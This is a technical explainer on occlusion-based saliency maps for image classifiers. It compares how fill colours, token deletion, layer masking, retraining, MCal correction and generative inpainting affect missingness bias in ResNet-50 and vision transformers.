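When covering part of an image changes a classifier's answer, the new answer may still be related to the original. WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning, can be used to score the similarity between any two labels. For example, "sea slug" scores as closer to "flatworm" than "crossword puzzle" does. In tests with a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S's were still related.

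Other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and Inception V3, behaved like ResNet-50. Filling the tiles with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the tiles reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the subject of a photograph after blurring all of it, so blurring removes only part of the content.

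### Eight fill colours for LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) depends heavily on covered images. Like the video version described earlier, it hides regions at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Each region's weight in that model is its importance. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 covered versions of each image and predicted the logit of the original top class.

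They made these maps with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1, which gives black, white, the three primary colours and their three pairwise mixtures. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of top-ranked tiles by Jaccard similarity, the number of tiles on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, while two lists of 20 tiles drawn at random from 196 share about two tiles on average and score about 0.05.

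For ResNet-50, maps made with patches of different colours agreed hardly better than random lists. Two researchers studying the same classifier and photograph would therefore have highlighted largely different parts of the image if one had used green patches and the other black.

The disagreement between the eight colours may also have causes other than missingness bias. Covering a region with its own colour fails to reveal whether that region matters, so each colour misses different regions. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, because the procedure estimates 196 weights from only 1,000 covered images. Repeating it with the same colour and new random selections would show how much.

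Agreement was necessarily perfect for ViT-S with deleted tokens because the method uses no colour. This agreement doesn't show that the map is correct.

Better evidence comes from hiding the top-ranked tiles and counting how many predictions change. Jain and colleagues did this with four rankings for each network: its own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other kind of network, and a random ranking. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the most predictions, the identical network's map came second, and the other two rankings changed few. On ResNet-50, all four rankings, including the random one, changed predictions at about the same rate, because the black tiles disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which parts of the image they covered.

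### How much of this reaches a sliding patch

These main results come from images with much of their area hidden, whereas an ordinary occlusion map is made by covering only a small part of the image at a time.

| What is hidden in a 224-pixel image | Share of the area | Equivalent in 16-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-pixel patch | 2% | 4 |
| One patch at MATLAB's default size | 4% | 8 |
| One 64-pixel patch | 8% | 16 |
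| One 90-pixel patch | 16% | 32 |
| ResNet-50's answers become largely irrelevant | 25% | 49 |
| Further examples printed by Jain and colleagues | 38% | 75 |
| Comparison of class frequencies | 50% | 98 |

Jain and colleagues plot curves that run from zero tiles removed, where every prediction is unchanged by definition, to well past 100. A 32-pixel patch corresponds to four removed tiles, and they give no numbers for that early part of the curves.

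Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) later repeated the experiment in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* and reported the share of unchanged predictions, averaged from nothing covered to everything covered. For ResNet-50 with random black tiles, the average was 0.193. If the share fell exponentially from 1, it would be about 0.90 after four tiles, so roughly one prediction in ten would have changed. With the least salient tiles covered first, the average was 0.608, and the same calculation gives about one in fifty. These estimates are rough because the exponential shape is an assumption. A curve that stays flat at first and then drops sharply could have the same average with almost no changes at four tiles.

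The arrangement of the black area also matters. With superpixels, removing the most salient ones hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, as expected, but with square tiles the result was the reverse. ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 0.340 over the curve when the most salient tiles, and so the object, went first, but only 0.181 when the order was random. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient tiles tend to lie together and leave one connected black area, while random tiles form a maze-like pattern across the picture.

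A sliding patch is a single square, so it can't look like a crossword. Jain and colleagues also found a weaker bias when they made the black area from very large squares, up to 56 pixels wide. Both points suggest that the bias in an ordinary occlusion map is much smaller than in their main results.

Covering even a small part of an image may mislead a classifier. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and checked whether each network still reported the same other objects. ResNet-50 changed its list more often than the vision transformer did. Some changes are legitimate, because a person holding something to one ear is good evidence for a mobile phone, but that applies to both networks. A person can fill far more of the frame than a 32-pixel patch, however, so this result doesn't measure the effect of small patches.

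The classifier's reaction to the patch itself matters most in the weak parts of a map. A reaction of 0.03 matters little if covering a dog's face lowers the probability by 0.60, but it could account for most of the drop if covering a collar lowers the probability by 0.04. Recording the most probable label at each position, as Zeiler and Fergus did, is a simple way to look for this reaction, because a label such as "crossword puzzle" or "envelope" would suggest that the classifier is responding to the patch.

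Methods that hide many regions at once are more likely to mislead the classifier. LIME and RISE typically hide about half of the image in each run, the level at which the class frequencies shifted so badly. Hiding many regions lets these methods find repeated evidence, but a convolutional network may classify the covered images as mazes. RISE's soft-edged masks may cause less trouble than hard black tiles.

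### When the outline gives the object away

A patch that follows an object's outline can leave the object recognizable. A black shape cut exactly around a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the classifier may go on predicting "sunglasses" even with all of the object's original pixels covered. The drop in the class score will then be too small to show how much the classifier relied on those pixels.

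Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether the outline of a covered region helps the network recognise the object. They covered objects along their exact outlines, then split the covering shape into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the image. The broken shape covers as much of the image in the same colour, but its outline no longer suggests the object. It also leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be higher than with the intact shape. A small difference suggests that the intact outline was helping the network.

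For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey fill than with the paper's own method, which keeps the outline from influencing the network. The fill colour increased the error because sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey. The silhouette can also cause the opposite error, making the drop for the correct class too large, when it supports a rival class. ResNet-50 classified prairie grouse covered in black as black grouse, a different bird, and confused covered bee-eaters with kites and vultures.

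In the superpixel maps of Seo and colleagues, a patch can reveal the shape of the object it covers because the patches are designed to follow edges. A superpixel that covers a whole dog, for example, has the outline of a dog. The patches' background-like colours should make this outline less visible than solid black would. A plain square reveals nothing about the object beneath it, though Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a rectangle might itself suggest a class such as "crate".

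### Deleting tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer can run without the covered region's tokens, so the researcher needs no fill. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so the network doesn't treat the two sides of the hole as neighbours.

On ImageNet, this nearly removed the bias by every measure Jain and colleagues used. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) adds selected examples in which vision transformers with deleted tokens classify partly hidden images correctly and ResNet-50 does not. The systematic evidence comes from Jain and colleagues.

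But deleting tokens explains only part of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels, the bias was already far weaker in ViT-S than in ResNet-50, and deleting tokens instead reduced it further. So even a plain black patch is probably safer with a vision transformer.

Running both versions also lets us estimate the two effects in the drop. We use the score with deleted tokens as an estimate of $F(x_{\bar P})$, and the difference between that score and the score with a black patch as an estimate of the black patch's own effect on the score.

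The patch's edges should line up with the tile grid. Jain and colleagues delete a tile's whole token even if the patch covers only part of the tile. A 35-pixel patch touches three or four tiles in each direction, so it deletes between 9 and 16 tokens. The deleted area is about two to three times the area of the patch and changes as the patch moves. A 32-pixel patch with a stride of 16 avoids this if it starts on the grid, because it always covers exactly four tiles.

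A map made this way still describes the original classifier, because the weights and the computation on uncovered images are unchanged. However, the network's training may not have included shortened lists of tokens. Deletion also removes only the colour of the patch, since the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal its outline.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking gives convolutional networks something close to token deletion. It carries a second grid through the network to mark each entry as visible (1) or hidden (0).

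At each convolution or pooling step, the software does three things:

1. It sets the hidden entries to zero, then fills a narrow rim just inside the hole with the average of the neighbouring visible entries. It repeats this inwards until the rim is as wide as the filter.
2. It applies the layer as usual.
3. It updates the grid of marks. An output counts as visible if at least one input under the filter was visible.

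Near the end of the network, ResNet-50 averages each feature map into one number. Layer masking averages only the visible entries. If one of the 49 entries in a 7 by 7 map is hidden, it divides the sum of the others by 48, so the hidden entry doesn't count as a zero and lower the average of every feature.

Without the rim, the sudden jump from image to zeros activates the filters that respond to edges, and a bright line appears in the feature maps. Averaged over several ways of covering the image, accuracy was 0.440 with grey fill, 0.450 with layer masking but no rim, and 0.560 with the full method, so nearly all of the gain came from using the rim to soften the edge. This is good evidence that a patch's sharp border misleads a convolutional network, separately from any effect of its colour.

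| Accuracy of ResNet-50, averaged over all covered fractions | Tiles, random order | Tiles, most salient first | Superpixels, random order | Superpixels, most salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.418 | 0.234 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 0.294 |

Layer masking also restores the expected result that hiding salient tiles lowers accuracy more than hiding random ones. With half of the tiles hidden at random, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of images correctly.

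Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 images, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the 20 tiles that each LIME map ranked highest. A larger drop in accuracy means the map had found tiles that mattered more to the classifier. Accuracy fell to 0.70 for maps made with black fill, 0.61 for grey and 0.33 for layer masking. They hid the tiles with grey in every case, which if anything should have favoured the grey maps, so layer masking's advantage looks real.

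Layer masking does not help every network. On EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose training had already included grey fills, a plain grey fill did better than layer masking. On DenseNet the two were equal in some tests. Like a grey fill, layer masking produces unusual values inside the network, and the grey fill disrupts some networks less.

Layer masking, like token deletion, leaves the weights and the score of an uncovered image unchanged, but it modifies the calculation for a covered image. The resulting map shows how the original filters respond to the visible part of the image, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. It does not predict how the deployed classifier would respond to a real grey sticker on the lens; a plain patch is better for that. Layer masking also requires access to every layer, so occlusion mapping with it is no longer a black-box method.

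### Training with covered images

If covered images mislead a classifier because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on some. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the tiles blacked out. The retrained network's predictions changed much less as tiles were removed. Its LIME maps also clearly beat a random ranking, a test the original network's maps had failed. Retraining ViT-S with deleted tokens changed little, because missing tokens had caused it few problems to begin with.

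During this training, the label stays the same even when the black tiles cover the whole object. The network can't recognise a dog that is fully covered, so the best it can do is learn how probable each label is given the visible part of the image. This probability is a reasonable interpretation of the score for an image with a missing region, and it is close to what the ideal function $F$ should return.

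The benefit depends on the fill used in training. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training recipe included grey fills. With superpixels removed at random, its average accuracy was 0.687 with grey fill and 0.498 with black. The standard network averaged 0.418 with grey and 0.347 with black. The recipe also differed in other ways, so grey fills may not explain the whole gain. The network trained with grey fills still used outlines as evidence for some classes, such as sunglasses. Many current training recipes include grey rectangles. Anyone making an occlusion map should find out whether the classifier was trained with a fill and, if so, use the same one.

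Retraining is the remedy that most clearly changes the subject of the map. The new network has different weights and may rely on different evidence, so a map of it says little about the network that a hospital is already using. Training ResNet-50 took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is a cost but not a prohibitive one. The better course is to train with covered images before deployment. The map then describes the network in use, and no second network is needed. (Some researchers retrain networks for a different purpose, to score finished maps.)

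### MCal, a correction of the logits

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, leaves the network alone and corrects its output. If $z$ is the list of logits for a covered image, the corrected list is

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row and one column per class, and $b$ adds a constant to each class. Together they contain 6 numbers for two classes, 20 for four, and about a million for a thousand. To find these numbers, the researcher covers parts of many images and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected output for each covered image matches the class the network predicted for the clean image as closely as possible. In one example, a covered brain scan gets 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumour" before the correction, and 40% and 60% after it. Each fit whose training Sridhar and colleagues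 examined took at most five seconds.

Because the bias grows with the covered area, they recommend a separate correction for each covered fraction. They used a vision transformer to compare this version with other remedies on three medical collections. The values are KL divergences averaged over covered fractions up to 15/16, and lower is better.

| Remedy | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
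|---|---|---|---|
| None (black fill) | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour as fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Hidden tiles masked out of attention | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining with covered images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

MCal removes more than 90% of the measured shift in all three collections. Retraining does about eleven times better than MCal on the brain scans, but worse on the other two collections.

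The third row of Sridhar and colleagues' results is surprising given the ImageNet findings. Preventing the other tokens from using hidden ones has nearly the same effect as deleting them, yet it hardly helped with X-rays and breast tissue and made the brain scans slightly worse. With up to fifteen sixteenths of a scan hidden, part of the shift in predictions may be a reasonable response to lost evidence rather than bias. ImageNet also has a thousand varied classes, whereas a network given only part of a tumour scan has few plausible answers besides "healthy". Still, the result shows that hiding tokens in a vision transformer does not avoid the problem on every kind of image.

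The effect of MCal on an occlusion map follows from the formula. Let $d_k(P)$ be the drop in the logit of class *k* when the patch is at position *P*. With one patch size and one correction, the corrected logit map for class *c* is

$$\text{constant} + \sum_k W_{ck}\, d_k(P)$$

The corrected map is therefore a weighted sum of the original classifier's maps for all its classes, plus the constant $b$ at every position. The constant can remove a reaction to the square that is equal everywhere, but such a reaction doesn't affect how the regions rank. MCal can reduce a reaction that varies with position only if another class's logit also changes with it, as a rising logit for "crossword puzzle" might. The correction may therefore do less for a sliding patch than the table suggests.

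If patches are so small that covering part of the image never changes the top class, the fitting error keeps shrinking as the entries of $W$ grow, and no finite best solution exists. The size of the corrected scores then depends on when the fitting stops. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting, which would also solve this problem.

They prove that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions. From this they infer that every fit arrives at the same solution, which is not quite right. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many different corrections fit equally well. This ambiguity affects maps of corrected logits, but not maps of corrected probabilities or log-odds.

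The map still partly describes the original classifier. Every number in it comes from the original network, whose weights never change. But the scores depend on both the network and the correction, which learned information from covered images that the network lacked.

### Is the bias only in the outputs?

Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the network's outputs, since a linear correction of the logits is enough to remove it. Earlier work treated the bias as a flaw deep in the network's representations, which would require retraining or a new architecture to fix.

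This argument has some merit. A linear correction can't create information, so if it restores the right class for a covered image, the logits must still have contained enough evidence for that class, here the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also report that the correction leaves accuracy about the same or improves it across the covered fractions. This result is important because the KL divergence alone would not support their claim. In the two-class example, adding a constant to the "tumour" logit until half the scans get that label brings the divergence to 0, even if the classifier's predictions are no better than chance.

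However, the comparison with retraining was uneven, because MCal used a separate correction for each covered fraction, while the retrained network had to handle all of them after training with each tile hidden half the time. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal typically did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all fractions. So some of its advantage comes from matching the correction to how much of the image is hidden.

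Layer masking shows that, at least in ResNet-50, the disturbance begins in the early layers, where filters respond to the edge of the covered area. Applying layer masking only in the first two of the network's four groups of layers gave more than half of its improvement over grey fill. This doesn't directly contradict Sridhar and colleagues, because a disturbance can begin in the first layers and still shift the logits regularly enough for a linear correction to undo it.

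It is an open question whether the correction also works for ResNet-50, the case that made the bias famous. The correction was tested on three collections of medical images, which resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do. The network was a vision transformer, the kind that Jain and colleagues found less prone to the bias. ResNet-50's predictions of "maze" and "crossword puzzle" are unrelated to the photograph, and its logits may no longer contain any evidence for the right class. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. A direct test would be to fit their correction to ResNet-50 and count how many of the "flatworm" predictions it restores.

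## Fills taken from the image or from other images

Layer masking, retraining and MCal change the classifier or the way it handles a covered image. Researchers can also leave the classifier unchanged and look for a better fill. Ideally, the fill would erase everything under the patch and still leave an ordinary-looking image. These two aims often conflict, because the most natural replacement for a region tends to resemble the original.

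A fill erases all the content under the patch only if changing those pixels beforehand would not change the fill. Otherwise, the fill carries information about that content, which the classifier may use.

### The local mean and blur

A local-mean fill sets the patch to the average colour of the visible pixels around it. It passes the test above because it uses no pixel from under the patch. In a photo of a white dog, it would replace the black nose with a pale area that blends into the fur better than a grey square would.

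Filling the patch with the local mean, the average colour of the surrounding pixels, fails on any uniform region larger than the patch. Inside the coat of a black dog, the surrounding pixels are black, so the fill is also black and the class score does not drop. The same happens in uniform regions of any other colour, such as clear sky, snow and painted walls, whereas a black patch misses only black regions.

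The averaging window also has to be large enough for the patch. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) replace each hidden pixel with the average of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window around it. This works because their method can hide scattered pixels and leave visible ones nearby. At the centre of a 35-pixel square patch, a 15 by 15 window contains no visible pixels, so a sliding patch of that size needs a wider window.

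Seo and colleagues take their background-like colours from the image border. They cut the image into 256 superpixels, average the colour of each one that touches the border, and keep the largest group of similar colours. Each hidden pixel then gets a random colour close to the centre of that group. The method assumes that the border shows mostly background, which fails for a close-up. It is also a poor test of whether the classifier uses the background's colour, because it replaces background with similar colours. Erasing the grass in their Samoyed photograph barely changed the score, but if grass dominates the border, they replaced it with grass-coloured pixels, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier ignored the grass's colour.

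Blur replaces each pixel under the patch with a weighted average of the original pixels around it, usually with Gaussian weights that shrink with distance. Their width, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the blur. Because the average includes covered pixels, blur fails the test above. It removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes, as a pattern of stripes shows. If the stripes vary in brightness like a sine wave and repeat every $\lambda$ pixels, blurring multiplies their contrast by

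$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 10$ pixels, a common setting, removes stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 29% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. A uniform region doesn't change, and neither does a sky that gets steadily lighter towards the horizon, because the lighter pixels on one side of each point balance the darker ones on the other. An occlusion map made with blur is therefore biased towards edges and texture, and it can show zero for a smooth region even if the classifier depends heavily on it.

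*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, by Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen, measures how much evidence a fill leaves behind. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and filled the outline in four ways. Inception-v3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% with content generated by a neural network and 4.4% with random noise. In a separate set of 2,000 images, blurring the whole picture left an average probability of 0.32 for the correct class.

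The fill that gives the lowest accuracy in this experiment isn't necessarily the best. A classifier may reasonably name some birds from their habitat, so even perfect removal of the bird wouldn't bring accuracy down to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. Noise may also lower accuracy because the classifier reacts to the noise itself. Accuracy with blur is 26.4%, twice the figure for grey, which shows that blur leaves a lot of evidence in place.

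### Noise, the farthest colour and the histogram

Random noise gives every pixel under the patch its own random colour. The colours don't depend on the original pixels, so noise removes all the original content, but the edge of the patch stays visible.

Noise can still produce a false zero, because a classifier may respond to the average over an area rather than to single pixels. If pixel brightness is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the average over a 32-pixel square is almost always within 0.03 of mid-grey. A feature that depends only on average brightness therefore responds to the noisy square as it would to a mid-grey one, and barely changes when the square covers a mid-grey region. Noise also has little effect on a region that already looks like noise, such as gravel or television static.

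The farthest-colour fill is meant to prevent colour blindness directly. Sturmfels and colleagues describe it for integrated gradients, under the name maximum distance baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour channel of each pixel becomes

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

This fill changes every value by at least 0.5, so no region can match its fill. However, Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image. Black letters on white paper become white letters on black paper and stay legible. A classifier that recognises letters by their shape would give the same score, so the map would show no drop over the text the classifier relied on.

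The fill is also erratic near the middle of the scale, where it turns a nearly uniform grey wall, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, into a speckle of white and black. The sign of the drop is hard to interpret too. If the score rises in proportion to a region's brightness, a region at 0.6 becomes black and has a positive drop, while an equally influential region at 0.4 becomes white and has a negative one.

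A histogram fill draws each hidden pixel at random from the pixel values of the same image. This preserves the overall mix of colours but destroys their arrangement. The fill changes little in regions that already have the image's most common colour. If 80% of a brain scan is black background, about 80% of the pixels in the fill are black, and a patch over a dark cavity changes only about one pixel in five. In a close-up of an orange, most of the fill is the colour of the orange, so the map may not reveal that a classifier depends on that colour.

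### Averaging over many fills

A single random fill may happen to resemble the original, or it may happen to resemble some other class. Drawing several fills and averaging the resulting scores reduces the influence of any one of them. If $q$ is the distribution from which the fills come and $r$ is one fill, the expected drop is

$$d_q(P) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\bigl[f(x_{P \leftarrow r})\bigr]$$

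In practice, the software draws $n$ fills and averages their scores. The typical error of this average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the error is about 0.06 with ten fills and 0.02 with a hundred. Each extra fill requires another run of the classifier at every position.

An occlusion map can miss a region whose colour matches the patch, and averaging maps over many patch colours doesn't always fix this. With a linear score, averaging the maps from a thousand random colours gives the same map as one patch of their average colour, just as averaging the black and white maps gave the mid-grey one.

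Averaging over fills does help with other classifiers. With the earlier score $(2x-1)^2$, covering a black region with a black or white patch leaves the score at 1, so neither patch shows that the score depends on the region. With fills of random brightness, the average score is ⅓ and the expected drop is ⅔. Recording how much the score varies between fills also shows the dependence in the linear case, because individual fills change the score even where the average score stays the same.

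The occluded area can also be filled with a patch from the same place in another photograph. This patch contains none of the original content and has natural colours and textures, although its edges rarely match the new surroundings. It may also contain evidence for a class, such as another dog's face, which is a reason to average over several photographs.

Filling the patch with content from the same position in other images can hide the importance of features that most of the images share there. In a collection of aligned portraits, a patch over the left eye would usually replace it with someone else's left eye. A face detector's score would barely change, so the map would show almost nothing there. The map correctly shows that this particular eye adds little compared with other people's eyes, but it doesn't show whether the detector needs an eye.

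### Ignoring or using the surroundings

Marginal sampling fills the occluded region with patches from other images, regardless of the pixels around it. These fills follow $p(x_P)$, where $x_P$ stands for the pixels in the region. Conditional sampling draws only content that fits the visible pixels, $x_{\bar P}$, so its fills follow $p(x_P \mid x_{\bar P})$.

Suppose the patch covers some of the grass in a photograph of a meadow. The score for "meadow" is 0.90 if the covered area is filled with grass and 0.40 if it is filled with anything else. Half the photographs in the collection have grass in that area, but 95% of those with grass all around it do.

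| Sampling | Average score with the region hidden | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875 | 0.025 |

The drops differ by a factor of ten, although the classifier, the photograph and the patch are the same. Marginal sampling measures the effect of replacing the grass with what usually appears there. Conditional sampling measures what the covered grass adds to the grass that is still visible, which is very little.

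Conditional sampling has a strong justification in probability theory. If the classifier's scores were the true class probabilities, averaging them over all content that fits the surroundings would give the probability of the class given the visible pixels, which is what the ideal function $F$ from the first section should return. Every practical version is an approximation, because real classifiers only estimate the true probabilities and nobody knows the exact distribution of image content.

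### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues based their prediction difference analysis on conditional sampling. The analysis extends a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who removed one feature at a time and treated it as independent of the others. Pixels are far from independent, so Zintgraf and colleagues keep the problem manageable by assuming that a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image.

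For ImageNet photographs, "Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions: Prediction Difference Analysis" hides an inner patch of 10 by 10 pixels and predicts its content from the rest of a surrounding 14 by 14 patch. This visible ring is 2 pixels wide and contains 96 pixels, or 288 colour values, compared with 300 in the inner patch.

The prediction comes from a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions that describes the average value of every pixel and how each pair of values varies together. In an earlier version of the work, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, estimated it from about 25,000 ImageNet patches of the outer size. Write $P$ for the inner patch, $R$ for the ring, $\mu$ for the averages and $\Sigma$ for the table of covariances. Given the ring, the inner patch then follows a Gaussian with

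$$\text{mean } \mu_P + \Sigma_{PR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}(x_R - \mu_R), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{PP} - \Sigma_{PR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\Sigma_{RP}$$

At each position, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Read the colours in the ring and compute the mean of the fill from them.
2. Draw ten fills from the Gaussian and run the classifier on each covered image.
3. Average the ten probabilities of the class.
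4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original probability.
5. Give each pixel the average result of the patches that covered it.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If two fills give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, their average is 0.745, which has base-2 log-odds of 1.55. Converting each probability to log-odds before averaging would give 3.31. Averaging the probabilities first is the natural choice here because it follows from the rule for removing an unknown quantity from a probability.

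Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on GoogLeNet with photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. For marginal sampling, they took patches from the same place in other images. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps also gave high values to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, most clearly for the saxophone. They report the same tendency throughout their experiments and use conditional sampling from then on.

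They judged this comparison by eye, and a tighter map isn't necessarily more accurate. Conditional sampling is bound to give lower values to predictable regions, because the fill there resembles the original. Whether those values should be low depends on what the map is meant to show.

The method is also slow, since it needs ten times as many runs as a plain patch of the same size and stride. Zintgraf and colleagues report 70 minutes per image for VGG and 20 minutes for AlexNet, the fastest of their three networks.

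Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans of people with and without HIV, with an inner cube 3 voxels wide and an outer cube 7 voxels wide. The scans are aligned, so each position shows roughly the same part of the brain in every scan, which makes the assumption that position doesn't matter doubtful. They therefore divided the volume into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells and let the fill depend on the cell as well as the neighbouring voxels, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret. The classifier was right only 69.3% of the time, and they make no medical claims for the maps.

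### Where the Gaussian goes wrong

The covariance in the formula doesn't depend on the colours in the ring, so the Gaussian adds the same amount of random variation around its mean in clear sky as in thick fur. This is probably too much for the sky and too little for the fur, so the fills can look unnatural in both.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show how Gaussian fills can mislead. VGG19 assigned a probability of 0.44 to the correct class for a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. Gaussian fills over the bird lowered this to 0.19, and fills over the background lowered it to 0.16, so a map based on these scores would rank the background above the bird. Yi and colleagues conclude that the probability fell because the image had become unfamiliar to the classifier, not because the background was important.

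PatchSampler, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, replaces the Gaussian. It takes the surrounding 24 by 24 pixels and predicts a probability for each of the 256 possible values of every colour channel in an 8 by 8 patch. The software draws eight fills from these predictions and averages the classifier's probabilities over these fills. With PatchSampler, replacing the ptarmigan's background barely changed the score, and the map highlighted the bird.

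One photograph can't show how often Gaussian fills cause such a reversal. But Yi and colleagues report that PatchSampler's fills are statistically much closer to real images than the Gaussian ones, which supports their explanation. They can compute a map for VGG19 in less than thirty minutes, and they found that two fills instead of eight give almost the same result in about a quarter of the time.

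### Fills painted by generative networks

An inpainter is a neural network that fills in a missing part of an image to match the rest. It can use much more of the image than a narrow ring around the gap, and it produces edges and textures as well as colours.

Chang and colleagues compared two such networks with simpler fills. Their method, FIDO, adjusts a mask over the whole image instead of sliding a patch. It gives every pixel a probability of staying visible, samples many random masks, fills the hidden pixels and adjusts the probabilities. In the main experiments, it searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the fill replaces all the others. Each map takes about a minute to compute.

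The maps were evaluated on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two measures, and lower is better for both. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the map's important pixels overlaps too little with a box drawn by a person. The saliency metric is computed by enlarging the contents of the map's box to full size and running the classifier on them. It is lower when the box is small and the classifier still gives a high probability.

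| Fill used by FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset average | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local mean | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| First inpainter (a variational autoencoder) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Second inpainter (CA-GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN, the stronger inpainter, has by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps select a few decisive pixels, so their boxes are much smaller than the boxes people draw around whole objects. This explanation is reasonable. A fixed box in the middle of every image also has an error of 46.9% without using the classifier, so localisation error is weak evidence of which fill is best.

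Agarwal and Nguyen raise a more serious objection to FIDO's use of the inpainter. To preserve a small region, FIDO uses the inpainter to fill in the whole background around an object, which the inpainter was not trained to do. In 50 photographs of birds, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. The classifier may then recognise a bird partly from features the inpainter added, which would make the preserved region look more sufficient than it is. The saliency metric partly addresses this problem because it uses only a crop of the original photograph.

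Agarwal and Nguyen instead used the same inpainter to fill small holes, which is closer to what it was trained to do. They tested 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, using two separate ResNet-50 classifiers. They slid a 29-pixel patch over each image with a stride of 3 and compared grey fills with inpainted ones.

Their most useful result for an ordinary occlusion map comes from a 53-pixel patch, which covers 5.6% of the image. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, a grey fill changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.04 for inpainting. This suggests that a single grey square can noticeably disturb the classifier, even though it hides far less than the tiles in Jain and colleagues' experiments. But the classifier's reaction to grey may not explain the whole difference.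 If the classifier used the lawn around a dog as evidence, grey would hide some of the lawn and the inpainter would paint it back.

Inpainting made the maps more consistent across patch widths from 5 to 53 pixels on two measures of visual similarity, but a comparison of how the maps ranked the pixels showed no clear gain. Localisation error fell only slightly, from 41.9% to 38.95%. Taking the entire image as the bounding box gives an error of 38.56% or 39.7% (the paper reports both), so neither sliding-patch map located objects much better than a method that ignores the classifier.

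The benefit of inpainting was clearer for LIME, which hides many regions at once. ResNet-50 assigned about a fifth of 100,000 images with grey fills to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainted fills, its predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes. When LIME was run repeatedly on a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the maps made with inpainting kept highlighting the dog's eye, while those made with grey fills changed almost at random. But grey fills gave more consistent maps for many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

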